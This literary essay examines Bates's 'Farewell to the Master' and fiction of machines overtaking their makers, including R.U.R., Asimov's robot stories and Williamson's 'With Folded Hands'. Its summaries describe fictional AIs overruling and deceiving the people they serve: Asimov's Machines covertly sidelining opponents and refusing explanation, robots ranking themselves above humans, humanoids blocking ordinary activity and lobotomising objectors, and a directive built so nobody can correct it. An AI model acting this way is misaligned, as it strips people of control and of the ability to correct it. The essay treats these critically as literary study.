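# Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master" and Early Fictions of Machine Dominance

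## What happens in "Farewell to the Master", and what does its ending reveal?

Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master" is a science fiction novelette first published in the American magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* in October 1940. A visitor from an unknown civilisation arrives in Washington with a giant robot, and a gunman kills him within moments. Everyone on Earth assumes the robot was his servant. In the last line, the robot tells a reporter that it is the master.

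In a master-servant reversal, the supposed servant either gains authority over the supposed master or is found to have it already. Other early fictions about machines, such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", show people losing control as the plot goes on. In "Farewell to the Master", the robot has the same standing throughout, and only the reporter's understanding of it changes. This makes the ending memorable, but the story reveals that the robot is in charge without explaining how it came to be in charge.

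Bates (1900–1981) came to science fiction as an editor. In his foreword to Alva Rogers's *A Requiem for Astounding* (1964), a fan's history of the magazine, he recalled that the publisher William Clayton wanted a magazine of historical adventure called *Torchlights of History*. Bates doubted that he could find enough stories and talked Clayton into a rival to *Amazing Stories* instead. He edited the new magazine, *Astounding*, for 34 issues, from January 1930 to March 1933, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Bates, Harry*. Clayton's company then went bankrupt, *Astounding* passed to another publisher, and Bates wrote only a few more stories over the next twenty years. By 1940 John W. Campbell was the editor, and "Farewell to the Master" appeared in the same issue as the second instalment of A. E. van Vogt's serial *Slan*, according to Emory University's contents list for *Astounding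 Science Fiction*.

In the same foreword, Bates wrote that almost everything people call science fiction is "fantasy and nothing else but". He objected only to the name, not to the stories. He thought a writer who really knew the sciences and had a strict conscience would be unable to finish most plots. He was writing about the whole field, 24 years after the novelette, so the remark cannot settle what he had in mind in 1940. It does count against treating him as a forecaster of future machines, and the story's central device, a robot rebuilding the dead from recordings of their voices, fits his description well enough.

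### The landing and the two nights in the museum

The story takes place in a future in which Earth has built two spaceships and crude robots answer visitors' questions in museums. One September afternoon, a green egg-shaped ship suddenly appears outside the Smithsonian Institution without anyone seeing it descend. After two days a ramp slides out, and a beautiful, obviously kind man walks down it. Close behind him is an eight-foot robot made of greenish metal shaped like human flesh and muscle. The man raises his arm in peace and says in accented English that he is Klaatu and this is Gnut. Then someone shoots him from a treetop. The police pull down a mentally unbalanced man who keeps crying that the devil has come to kill everyone on Earth. Gnut turns his body slightly, moves his head twice and stops.

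Gnut stays motionless for three months. The authorities bury Klaatu in a marble tomb in the Tidal Basin, along with a small box of records that includes the film of his arrival. The ship and the robot are too heavy to move, so the Smithsonian builds a new wing around them, where crowds listen to a recorded lecture by a man named Stillwell. Cliff Sutherland, a freelance press photographer who saw the killing, visits regularly. When he compares pictures he took on two successive days, he notices that Gnut's foot covers a line on the floor in the second but not the first. He tells nobody and hides in the museum for the night.

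After a long wait in the dark, Cliff looks out from his hiding place and sees Gnut coming towards him. Gnut stands over him for what feels like a very long time, then turns and walks into the ship. Some time after two in the morning a mockingbird sings, although it is December, and then drops dead. Before dawn a gorilla bounds out of the ship. It fights Gnut, smashes the museum's six robot attendants, weakens for no visible reason and dies. Gnut looks down at it with an expression that Cliff takes for grief, then carries it inside.

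On the second night Cliff brings a ray gun. He hears Stillwell's lecture begin inside the ship, stammer where the recording does not, and give way to a scream. Stillwell runs out. He remembers making the recording and then finding himself in a box with Gnut above him, and he dies on the floor within minutes. Gnut lays him beside the wrecked attendants and brings out the bodies of the gorilla, the bird and a second, identical Stillwell. At this Cliff panics, beats on the doors until a guard opens them, and sells his story to a news syndicate. The next day the real Stillwell turns up alive and well.

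### The attempts to make Gnut safe

Long before those two nights, scientists had tried to make sure that Gnut could never move again. Unable to cut his metal or find a way into it, they sent huge electric currents through him, heated every part of his shell, kept him for days in gases, acids and corrosive solutions, and turned every known kind of ray on him. In his lecture, Stillwell assures visitors that after this treatment Gnut "cannot possibly have retained the ability to function in any way".

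That assurance rested on very little evidence. Gnut had stood still since the killing, before any scientist touched him, so his stillness afterwards did not show that the treatment had worked. Nobody could test whether he was disabled or waiting. The scientists knew that everything they had applied had failed even to mark his finish, which should have made them doubt that they had disabled him.

After Cliff's second night, about thirty-five officials and scientists question him. He tells them that he saw no evidence of damage, and that Gnut is potentially very dangerous, though he feels that the robot means him no harm. They are considering encasing Gnut in a block of "glasstex", a transparent plastic, and one of them asks whether Cliff thinks Gnut would *permit* it, which implies that the robot might be able to stop them. Cliff guesses that Gnut probably would permit it, since he put up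 with the acids and the heat, and advises them to work by day because Gnut seems to move at night. Workmen pour the block that afternoon, with about eight feet of solid plastic on every side of Gnut and above his head.

That night Gnut heats his body until it glows red and melts his way out of the glasstex, which sets as it cools and softens again when heated. The officials knew that he could survive heat, because their own laboratory had failed to harm him with it, but they could not have known that he could generate it.

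The army is waiting outside with ray projectors and a large tank. The rays melt the museum's metal doors but do not affect Gnut. A shell from the tank tears a hole twenty feet wide in the building. Gnut gets up from the debris, sidesteps the gun as it swings after him, and breaks its breech with one blow of his fist while the crew scatters. Then he uproots the tree from which Cliff has been broadcasting, sets Cliff on his shoulders, and walks towards the Tidal Basin. The guns follow them but do not fire, and Cliff hopes this is because he is there.

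### The second Klaatu and the last line

At the tomb, Gnut breaks open the marble, lingers over the body and takes only the box of records. He carries Cliff back to the ship and sets him free, but Cliff jumps aboard as the ramp closes. In a small laboratory, Cliff watches Gnut fit the film into an apparatus connected to a coffin-like box. Klaatu's voice repeats his greeting, and a living Klaatu sits up.

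This second Klaatu explains that every body makes a characteristic sound, and that Gnut has built a machine that recreates a body from a recording of its sound. Cliff works out that the bird and the gorilla came from animal recordings in a briefcase a museum official had lost, and that the two Stillwells came from the recorded lecture. Each copy dies within minutes because it inherits slight imperfections in its recording, and the new Klaatu is dying too.

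Cliff thinks that if Gnut had the equipment that recorded Klaatu's voice, he could study its faults and cancel them out. Gnut, who has never spoken to him before, seizes him and orders him in perfect English to fetch it. Klaatu asks Cliff to stay with him to the end, and dies. Cliff then tells the officials waiting outside part of what he has seen. They believe him, and for two hours the most senior people in the country use all their influence to get the equipment. Bates doesn't mention any of them objecting or setting conditions.

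Currents, acid, plastic and artillery could not restrain Gnut, but he gets the equipment he wants by having Cliff, a sympathetic human, pass on his request. Providing it is not a surrender. The killing of Klaatu has shamed the people of Earth, who fear that his civilisation may retaliate, and the equipment offers a chance to undo the crime. It gives Gnut no hold over the planet, and he leaves as soon as he has it. Still, Cliff and the officials are all mistaken about whom they are helping.

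At the door of the ship, Gnut hands out the body of the second Klaatu. Cliff asks him to tell his master, the Klaatu yet to come, that the first Klaatu's death was an accident for which all Earth is sorry. Gnut gently answers that he has known it. When Cliff presses him to promise to pass on the message, Gnut says, "You misunderstand. I am the master." The ship vanishes. Cliff keeps those words to himself until he dies, and the public goes on believing what the museum told it.

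### How Bates prepares the ending

Bates tells nearly the whole story from Cliff's point of view, and the narration presents Cliff's belief that Klaatu is Gnut's master as fact. At the tomb, the narrator says that Gnut "paid final respect to his beautiful and adored master". Stillwell calls Klaatu the robot's master in the lecture, and so does a museum guard. All three are judging only by appearances. Klaatu came down the ramp first, did the talking and looked like a noble human being, while Gnut looked like a far better version of the machines that stand along the museum wall and answer questions.

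A second reading reveals the hints. Klaatu's greeting gives two names and no ranks. Whenever Cliff sees the ship opened, Gnut opens it. The second Klaatu tells Cliff that "unlike us, Gnut has great powers", and the word "us" groups Klaatu with the humans. The plainest clue comes when Klaatu, failing, says that he and Cliff have much to ask each other, about Cliff's civilisation and Gnut's. Cliff, thinking Klaatu has left himself out, politely adds, "And yours." Klaatu repeats, "And Gnut's," and Cliff notices nothing odd. Because Klaatu had already mentioned Gnut's civilisation before Cliff spoke, the repetition sounds like a very quiet correction, though he could also be adding Gnut's name so that his companion shares the credit.

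One gesture, however, suggests that Klaatu is the master. When Gnut starts pushing Cliff towards the door to fetch the equipment, Klaatu raises his hand and says there is no hurry, and Cliff stays. On a first reading, Klaatu seems to be calling off his servant. After the last line, he may be only a dying man asking for company, and Gnut a powerful friend who lets him have it. Bates seems to have written the scene to support both readings.

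The final words also change the meaning of the title. Until then, the master appears to be Klaatu, to whom Earth says farewell at a state funeral, Gnut at the tomb and Cliff at the deathbed. Once Gnut is revealed as the master, the farewell becomes Cliff's conversation with him at the ship's door, though Cliff didn't know this as they spoke. The apology Cliff asks Gnut to take to the master has therefore reached him, and Gnut has just replied that he already knew.

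### What Gnut may be master of

Bates never tells the reader who made Gnut. Readers may infer from the last line that a people like Klaatu's built robots, that the robots surpassed them, and that authority then passed to the robots. Gnut's powers fit this account, and so does the word "robot", which suggests manufacture. But the idea that humans made Gnut appears only in Cliff's thoughts. He wonders what the thoughts of "a man-made machine" could be, and imagines "one branch of the race of man" setting the eyes in that metal face. The inference that the robots overtook their makers is perhaps natural, but it relies on the assumptions of Cliff, who is also sure that Klaatu is the master until the ending proves him wrong.

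One could equally suppose that Gnut's kind made Klaatu's or keeps it as a pet, though there is no direct evidence for either. In the only act of making that anyone witnesses aboard the ship, Gnut makes a Klaatu, who says that Gnut "has made me again". The civilisation Klaatu names is also Gnut's. But "made me again" most simply means that Gnut restored him. Klaatu talks like an educated adult who expects to exchange knowledge with Cliff as an equal, and Gnut let him speak for both of them at the landing. Ross Rocklynne's "Quietus", published in the previous month's *Astounding*, uses a related idea. In it, alien observers find a young man and a talking crow on a ruined Earth and have to guess which is the intelligent being and which the animal. A review in the magazine Strange Horizons pairs the two endings as reminders that appearances mislead an outsider about who ranks above whom.

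The most cautious reading applies Gnut's claim only to the two travellers. When Cliff asks him to carry a message to "your master", Gnut replies that Cliff has misunderstood and that he, Gnut, is the master. Strictly, this means only that nobody aboard the ship stands above Gnut. It leaves open the status of robots in general and whether Klaatu was a servant, a subject, a junior colleague or a spokesman whom Gnut had chosen for his reassuring face. This reading needs the fewest assumptions, but the phrase about Gnut's civilisation is hard to reconcile with a purely private arrangement. Most likely, Gnut belongs to a society in which beings like him have high standing. Bates does not explain how that society came about or whether beings like Klaatu ever ruled it.

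The SF Encyclopedia instead says the twist demonstrates the pitfalls of interpreting nonhuman relationships in human terms. This reading suits the story better than any invented history, because the story shows humans making that mistake from the lecture onwards. But "master" is itself a human term, and Gnut uses it. He could have told Cliff that neither he nor Klaatu was the other's master, but he only reverses the roles. Cliff was apparently right that one of them was master, but wrong about which. Strange Horizons therefore seems to go too far in claiming that the revelation questions the validity of such power relations, since Gnut shows no doubt about his own.

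The anthropologist Morton Klass (1983) read the story more narrowly in *The Artificial Alien*. Klass argued that much mid-century science fiction assumed the robot would always be the servant and the human its master, however capable the robot became. In a footnote, Klass credits Bates with examining some implications of "this curious assumption". Cliff holds this assumption despite mounting evidence against it. By the time Gnut stands inside the glasstex, Cliff regards him as really alive, with purposes, feelings and a will of his own, but it still does not occur to Cliff that Gnut might have no master.

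Gnut's feelings are the hardest evidence to interpret. He handles the dead gently, his face twists as if with pain when Klaatu says that he is dying, and everything he does in the story serves to bring Klaatu back. Readers who take him for a servant see this as devotion. Once they know that he is the master, they can see it as a superior's care for someone he loves. Bates prepares for this second reading early on, when he compares Gnut lifting the dead gorilla to a father lifting a sick child. Gnut's tenderness therefore doesn't show whether he is servant or master, but it does suggest that he isn't a tyrant. So does his restraint. He twice has Cliff helpless in front of him and walks away, and when the tank fires a shell at him, he responds by disabling the gun.

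But Gnut also makes two conscious copies of Stillwell to improve his method before he tries it on Klaatu, and at least one of them dies terrified. Gnut looks sad afterwards. He does not appear to have asked anyone's permission, and no human in the story could have refused it.

A flaw in the plot also limits how much power one should ascribe to Gnut. Strange Horizons asks why so advanced a being should need Cliff to suggest getting the original equipment, and why, after travelling with Klaatu, he has no other recording of Klaatu's voice. Bates probably needed something for his human hero to do. Within the story, though, the scene means that the master of the ship is neither all-knowing nor self-sufficient. He can ignore Earth's weapons, but he misses an idea that occurs to a news photographer and depends on people to bring him what he lacks.

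### Reception

Rogers, who had read *Astounding* since the age of eleven and admitted to writing out of nostalgia, called Bates's story the classic of its issue and "by all odds the best of his sparse output". He thought Bates's last story for the magazine, "A Matter of Speed" (1941), was a great disappointment. The Science Fiction Awards Database's page *Harry Bates* lists five books that reprinted "Farewell to the Master" between 1946 and 1984, beginning with the anthology *Adventures in Time and Space*. Isaac Asimov, best known for his stories about obedient robots, co-edited two of them. His co-editors on the second, *Machines That Think* (1984), included Patricia Warrick, a scholar of artificial intelligence in fiction.

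In 2016 the World Science Fiction Convention gave retrospective Hugo awards for work from 1940. Bates's story was a finalist for best novelette but lost to Robert Heinlein's "The Roads Must Roll", as Locus reported in *1941 Retro Hugo Awards Winners* (2016). The film adaptation, *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), dropped the story's final twist, and the 2008 remake removed the last traces of it, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Day the Earth Stood Still, The*.

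## How had earlier fiction explained machines overtaking their makers?

Bates never explains how Gnut came to be master. Earlier fiction had offered two explanations, that people might become unable to do without machines or that the machines might rebel. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) uses only the first. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) ends with artificial workers massacring people, but long before then, people depend on these workers so heavily that nobody dares to stop making them.

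### Dependence in *Erewhon*

In a preface to *Erewhon*, Butler traced the book to "Darwin among the Machines", an article he wrote in New Zealand and published in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". The novel's narrator visits a hidden country whose people had given up most of their machinery centuries earlier. Three chapters called "The Book of the Machines" summarise the treatise that persuaded them.

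The professor who wrote the treatise argues that consciousness once appeared in a world that had none, so it could also appear in machines. Machines may show little sign of it now, but molluscs aren't very conscious either, and machines have developed far faster than animals did. Machines can't reproduce unaided, but neither can red clover, which needs bees to pollinate it, just as machines need people to build them.

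The professor then takes up the reply that machines exist only to serve. "But the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master," he answers, because people would already suffer terribly if they stopped looking after their machines. If every machine vanished, along with all knowledge of how to make one, he thinks humanity would die out within six weeks. Competition leaves anyone who neglects his machines or uses inferior ones worse off, so self-interest leads people to keep improving them and to spend their lives tending them. This process doesn't require any machine to disobey. The professor says the machines will "rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us", and he expects people to be fairly comfortable, as domestic animals are.

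The argument is weakest where it moves from dependence to mastery. People would starve without their crops, but their crops don't rule them. The argument does support a narrower claim, that a society can lose the ability to give something up while its people are still giving the orders. Butler's Erewhonians do manage to go back, but they fight a civil war over it that is said to have halved the population. They abolish everything invented in the previous 271 years, a limit they settle on after a long dispute over a washerwoman's mangle.

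It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. In another preface, he denied mocking Darwin and called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". Whether or not Čapek had read those chapters, he made the same point about dependence in a play half a century later, and added a revolt.

### The plot of *R.U.R.*

An amateur company in the Czech town of Hradec Králové first performed Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) in January 1921. It ignored instructions to wait for the National Theatre in Prague, which fined it heavily, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, explains that *robota* was the forced labour of serfs and that its Slavic root means "slave".

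In David Wyllie's translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921), the robots come from a factory on a remote island. Old Rossum, a scientist, discovered a substance that behaves like living tissue and tried to build a complete human being from it to prove that nobody needed God. His nephew, young Rossum, wanted workers, so he left out everything that weaving or calculating does not require, such as feeling happy, playing the violin and going for walks. Harry Domin, who runs the factory, says that the best sort of worker is the cheapest. A robot costs 120 dollars, replaces two and a half people and lasts up to twenty years, and the factory makes fifteen thousand a day. Domin accepts that the robots will put every human worker out of a job, but he promises that within ten years everything will be free and people will have nothing to do but perfect themselves.

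Helena Glory arrives on behalf of the League of Humanity, which wants to free the robots. She takes Domin's robot typist for a woman and his fellow managers for robots. The robots want nothing, and the typist calmly agrees that she would let the staff cut her open. But now and then a robot grinds its teeth or smashes whatever it is holding. The managers call this "robot cramp" and scrap the robot as defective. Dr Gall, the head of research, is also working on nerves for pain, for the purely industrial reason that robots that feel none keep damaging themselves. The Spectator (1923), reviewing the play in London, called the gift of pain "the beginning of the end".

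Helena marries Domin and stays. Over the next ten years, human workers rise up and smash robots, and the robots receive weapons to defend themselves and kill many people. Governments buy robots as soldiers, and a commander orders them to massacre seven hundred thousand civilians. Women stop having children. Helena is afraid that the robots will come to hate people, and she begs Gall to make them more human so that the two sides can understand each other. He secretly alters a few hundred, who become aware of their strength and come to hate people.

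In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Helena puts the robot Radius in the library so that he can read everything and show the world that robots are people's equals. After he smashes some of the factory's moulds, she tries to save him from the scrap heap, and he tells her, "I wish to have no master." She assures him that nobody would give him orders. When he says he wants to be the master of others, she offers him charge of other robots, but he replies, "I wish to be the master of people." The 1923 English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair has "I don't want a master" and "I want to be master over people", so the demand does not depend on one translator's wording. Helena has offered Radius freedom and equality, and neither satisfies him. Damon, another robot, later says that such ideas come from reading human history, where one learns that being like people means killing and dominating.

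Helena has Radius spared. The robots' first union, founded in Le Havre, then calls on robots everywhere to exterminate mankind, keep the factories and go back to work. Radius leads the robots who surround the managers' house, and when a manager aims at him from the window, Helena begs for his life again.

The managers decide to give the robots old Rossum's manuscript in exchange for their own lives, although Domin warns that people would never regain control. Robots cannot reproduce, and nobody can make new ones without the manuscript, because Gall remembers most of the formula except two vital ingredients. But Helena burned both copies that morning, hoping children would be born again once the factory had to close. Busman, the commercial director, runs out to offer the robots half a billion in cash and cheques instead, and dies on the electric fence his colleagues have set up.

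The robots kill everyone except Alquist, the head of construction, who has taken to laying bricks to calm himself. Radius spares him because he works with his hands like a robot, and tells him, "You will serve robots."

The robots are now the masters, but they will wear out and cannot make replacements, because the factory's machines produce only lumps of flesh. They have searched the world for other people and found none, so they turn to Alquist, their last human servant. They call him "sir", offer to pay him anything, threaten to kill him and beg for his pity. But Alquist is a builder and never knew the formula. At the robots' insistence, he tries dissecting Damon alive and cannot go through with it. He later discovers that two of Gall's robots, Primus and a second Helena, are each willing to die for the other, and he sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

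Like Gnut, these robots have overcome human weapons and still need something from a human, but they have killed everyone who might have provided it.

### What the play is about

George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined the public discussion of *R.U.R.* in London. Čapek thought that critics were paying too much attention to one of his devices, and replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* reports. Michael Delahoyde quotes him telling the *Saturday Review* that he had wished to write "a comedy, partly of science, partly of truth". The comedy of science, in a line that Jordan quotes, is that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". The comedy of truth is that the characters disagree and are all, in Čapek's view, right, including the robots. Given this view, it is not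 surprising that the besieged managers offer several explanations of the disaster, or that critics have continued to do so.

The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Robots* takes the origin of the word as a clear sign that Čapek meant to comment on slavery, class, race and social revolution. Much in the plot supports this, since the factory sells robots as property and the robots call man a parasite in their manifesto. But after they win, the robots work longer hours and fill the warehouses with goods for a next generation that they cannot make. Because they keep the life their masters designed for them, the play works rather better as a satire on industry than as a story of liberation.

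Several of the managers blame the way the company did business. Alquist says mankind is about to perish for the sake of shareholders' dividends. Busman says the company made too many robots because everyone ordered them, and that a revolt was bound to come once the robots were stronger than people. When Gall confesses to his experiment, Busman works out that it altered only about one robot in a million and concludes that it hardly matters.

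Busman overlooks what those few robots did. Radius leads the attack on the island. Damon, whom Gall considered his best, went to a firm in Le Havre, where the first union appeared, and later speaks for the robot government. The revolt's mass-produced army probably got its leaders from Gall's experiment. In the 1923 version, Gall adds that universities have petitioned for limits on production, but that the shareholders refuse and governments want more soldiers. That speech would be good evidence that the play is about reckless manufacture, but it is missing from Wyllie's translation, and early English editions adapted the play freely, according to the literary journal Blackbird (2022).

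Other readers focus on the loss of human purpose. Jordan argues that people were doomed even before Radius led the revolt, since they had already lost the ability to reproduce. *Prove You're Not a Robot*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, finds in the play a fear that humanlike machines will turn into machinelike humans. Alquist says that women have stopped having children because nobody is needed any more, and that a paradise without work is a curse. The infertility works better as a symbol than as biology, since Alquist gives no biological cause and Gall admits that scientists don't understand it.

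Gall is more convincing on why nobody stops making robots. When Helena asks whether anyone is urging the company to halt production, he says that people would lynch anyone who tried, because robots make life so much easier, and that it may already be too late to go back. This explanation is close to Butler's and doesn't depend on a mysterious infertility. The revolt destroys a society that had already given up its ability to go back.

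Čapek would have objected to calling his robots machines. In a 1935 newspaper column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), he insisted that he had imagined them as products of chemistry, and he rejected "with outright horror" the idea that machines could replace people or that rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He had meant the play as a protest against "the mechanical superstition of our times". The public preferred metal robots, and he conceded defeat.

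### Magazine robots before 1940

Metal robots were common in American science fiction magazines by then. In Harl Vincent's "Rex", which *Astounding* published in June 1934, a robot takes over the world and is about to remake humans in the image of robots when his regime falls.

John W. Campbell, not yet the magazine's editor, was more interested in dependence. In his story "Twilight" (1934), a time traveller visits a distant future where perfect machines still run the cities, but the dwindling human race has lost its curiosity and no longer understands how the machines work. Before leaving, he has machines start building one that will be curious. In "The Machine" (1935), a machine that has supplied every human need concludes that its help is ruining people, and leaves so that they will have to look after themselves. Butler's professor would have recognised both societies, though he would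 not have expected a machine to stop helping humans for their own good.

After stories of conquest like "Rex", the balance "soon swung in favour of sympathy", according to the SF Encyclopedia. In Eando Binder's "The Robot Aliens" (1935), machines come to Earth in peace but are abused by hostile humans, much as Klaatu is five years later. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), spacefaring robots learn that humans created them and accept the disappointment nobly. Binder's "I, Robot" (1939) began a popular series about Adam Link, a well-meaning robot. Isaac Asimov later said that he devised his laws for robots in response to a widespread "Frankenstein complex", but the Encyclopedia finds little evidence of this in the robot stories of around 1940.

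Regular readers of *Astounding* had already met gentle robots, so Bates was not answering a uniform fear of them, and Gnut's grief over the dead gorilla would not have seemed outlandish. His high rank was probably more novel. The Encyclopedia names only two stories from this period that give robots a higher status than humans, Bates's and Eric Frank Russell's "Jay Score", which appeared seven months later.

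Butler and Čapek show power passing from people to machines, so people in both works have a chance to intervene. The Erewhonians destroy their machines, and Domin could have closed the factory when Helena asked him to. Bates's humans never get such a chance, though they could have realised sooner whom they were dealing with.

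## How do obedient machines come to rule in Asimov, Williamson and the 1951 film?

Isaac Asimov and Jack Williamson imagined machines that gain authority while obeying the rules their makers gave them, unlike the robots of *R.U.R.*, which take power by disobeying. In the 1951 film of Bates's story, people deliberately give robots authority.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure "a human being" or to stand by while one comes to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov (1969) set out all three laws above the text of *Feminine Intuition*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the laws emerged from the April 1941 story "Reason", and Asimov insisted on calling John W. Campbell their co-creator.

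Asimov said the laws were meant to answer the "Frankenstein complex", the fear that an artificial creature will turn on its maker. He introduced the term in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Many of his own characters have this fear, whether or not other writers of 1940 shared it. In "Robbie", the first story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a mother wants to get rid of her daughter's robot nursemaid because she worries that "some little jigger will come loose". Her husband replies that a robot would stop working long before its First Law could fail.

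In a 1981 passage that Aberystwyth University quotes, Asimov wrote that a machine becomes frightening "in exact proportion" as human control decreases. He also argued that people had always dealt with the harms of technology by adding more technology, as when they built chimneys to get rid of smoke. The Three Laws are such a fix. They deal with robots that attack people or malfunction, but they don't settle who should be in charge. Because the Laws are ranked, a robot has grounds to disobey whenever it judges that an order would lead to harm.

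### How Asimov's robots gain authority

Asimov wrote "Reason" in October and November 1940, just after Bates's story appeared, and it too has a robot with no human master. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, work with the robot QT-1, or Cutie, on a space station that beams energy to the planets. Cutie can't believe that creatures so weak and short-lived made him. He decides that the station's power source did, and calls it the Master. The engineers assemble another robot in front of him to prove him wrong, but he answers that they only put together parts the Master had provided. The other robots become his disciples and stop obeying the men, who lose control of the station. When a storm threatens to push the beam off target and burn populated areas, Cutie holds it perfectly steady, even though he doesn't believe that the Earth exists.

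Powell concludes that Cutie has been following the Laws without knowing it. Cutie can control the beam better than a human can, so letting the men do it would endanger people on Earth. Because the First Law outranks the Second, he has to refuse their orders and keep them away from the controls, so serving humans gives him authority over them. The engineers decide that his beliefs don't matter as long as he does the job, and they start wondering how to spread his religion to other teams of robots. They can be relaxed about this because they will go home at the end of their tour.

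A critic would answer that Powell finds this explanation only after the storm has passed, and that it requires the First Law to protect people whom Cutie thinks are imaginary. One good performance could also be luck, because a robot that worships a power source might just like to keep its dials steady. The men can also no longer give the station new instructions. If Earth needed the beam switched off, someone would have to persuade Cutie, who acts as the power source's prophet.

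In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, the same kind of authority covers the whole world. Giant computers called the Machines, which also follow the Three Laws, run the economy so well that war and unemployment have ended. Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* explains that no purely human check on the Machines is possible, because each generation of them helped to build the next. When small errors appear and a few people lose their jobs, the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, asks the Machines why. They reply, "The matter admits of no explanation." Byerley discovers that the people affected have links to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and he suspects its members of sabotage.

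Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. They work for all humanity rather than for any single person, so their First Law has become "No Machine may harm humanity" (quoted in Shmoop's *I, Robot Morality and Ethics Quotes*). Humanity would suffer if it lost the Machines, so they have to protect themselves. They do this by easing their opponents out of influential positions, harming each as little as possible. They won't explain themselves because the truth would hurt people's pride.

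Asimov's Machines gain their authority when the duty to protect "a human being" becomes a duty to protect "humanity". A person can tell a robot that its protection is unwelcome, but humanity cannot object collectively, so the Machines decide what is good for it and overrule any individual who disagrees.

Byerley protests that the Society must then be right, and that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that mankind never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it didn't understand. He calls this horrible, and she says it may be wonderful. Her optimism resembles Asimov's. In a master's thesis, Googe (2017) argues that even after the Second World War Asimov still believed technology could help humanity and prevent conflict. But Calvin is partial to robots, which she calls "a cleaner, better breed than we are" at the start of *I, Robot*,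 and the Machines never confirm her account of what they are doing.

Deseret News (2026) finds it alarming that the errors fall mainly on an activist group whose members the Machines can identify. Each member suffers little harm, but the principle is serious. If the Machines treat any attempt to remove them as a danger to humanity, they will also have to frustrate a peaceful campaign that has good reasons behind it. Byerley plans to outlaw the Society and bar its members from responsible jobs. This is harsher than anything the Machines do, but the public could see it and vote him out. EBSCO notes that the Machines have also made themselves indispensable, which is how Butler's professor expected machines to rule.

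In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the public's fear of robots has kept them off the Earth, and the company that makes them wants to bring them back. The Second Law stands in the way, because a robot among the public would have to obey children, fools and criminals. The director of research builds two robots, George Nine and George Ten, that can learn to judge whose orders deserve more weight by a person's mind, character and knowledge, regardless of outward form. The Georges solve the company's problem by proposing robot birds and insects, which are too simple to need the Three Laws and will get people used to robots. The company then puts the Georges in storage, where they keep talking. One asks the other which of the reasoning beings he has met is superior by these standards, and the other chooses the robot who asked.

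The robots can come to rule because the Laws don't define "human being". TV Tropes explains that the robots can't judge by appearances, so they conclude that they are human themselves, and superior to people of flesh and blood. They can then keep all three Laws while putting their own orders and safety ahead of those of flesh-and-blood people.

The director is pleased with the birds and insects, and doesn't object to the result only because he doesn't know about it. The Georges accept it because it follows from their instructions. Their logic is hard to fault, but a critic would object that the company wrote a test of fitness without saying who was eligible, and then built the strongest candidates. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts this story among those that completed the rehabilitation of the robot, since it ends by identifying the robot as thoroughly human. That seems too cheerful,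 because the Georges put themselves at the top of humanity instead of asking to join it as equals.

### Williamson's humanoids

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947) offers almost none of the comfort that Asimov's characters usually find in the outcome. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers, finds a new shop run by small, graceful black robots called humanoids. Their sign gives their Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". A single great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all.

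Williamson's humanoids take over the town by offering good service. Every home gets a free trial, and the humanoids ask people to sign over their property in exchange for care. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he no longer has to work. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, refuses to keep financing Underhill. When he insists that he prefers to run his own business and take care of himself, the humanoid in his office tells him that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. Underhill has in effect given an order to a machine whose directive includes the word "obey". Williamson does not rank the parts of the directive as Asimov ranks his Laws, but the humanoids put guarding people above obeying them, and this gives them their authority.

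The humanoids treat almost everything as harmful. After Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid tells him that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that there will be no need for police once the humanoids supervise everyone completely. In time they take away tools, because people might cut themselves, and end dangerous sports and laboratory research. They fit houses with doors that only a humanoid can open. Music is still safe, but Underhill's daughter, who was going to be a great musician, no longer sees the point of practising when the humanoids play so much better. The directive makes no allowance for a person who would accept a small risk for something he values, so the humanoids have no reason to stop.

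People who lose everything they enjoyed doing become miserable, and the humanoids regard misery as another kind of harm. They are prepared to treat it with permanent tranquillisers or a prefrontal lobotomy, after which the people best able to tell the humanoids that they have failed can no longer do so.

Sledge, the Underhills' elderly lodger, invented the humanoids and has been running from them for nearly fifty years. He had earlier discovered the force that powers them, and Wing IV used it to fight a war that left the planet in ruins. He designed the humanoids to protect people from one another, and because of that war he made sure that nobody could turn them into weapons by changing the Prime Directive. When he realised what the directive was doing to people, he couldn't change it either. Allowing corrections would have required someone to tell an inventor's correction from a tyrant's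 interference, and Sledge had trusted nobody, including himself, to do that.

With Underhill's help, he builds a device to stop the humanoids from a distance, but it doesn't work. He falls ill and has to accept their medical care. Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* recounts that after the operation, the humanoids say a brain tumour had caused his belief that he created them. Underhill hastily assures them that he is perfectly happy and needs no surgery. On the way home he sits with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

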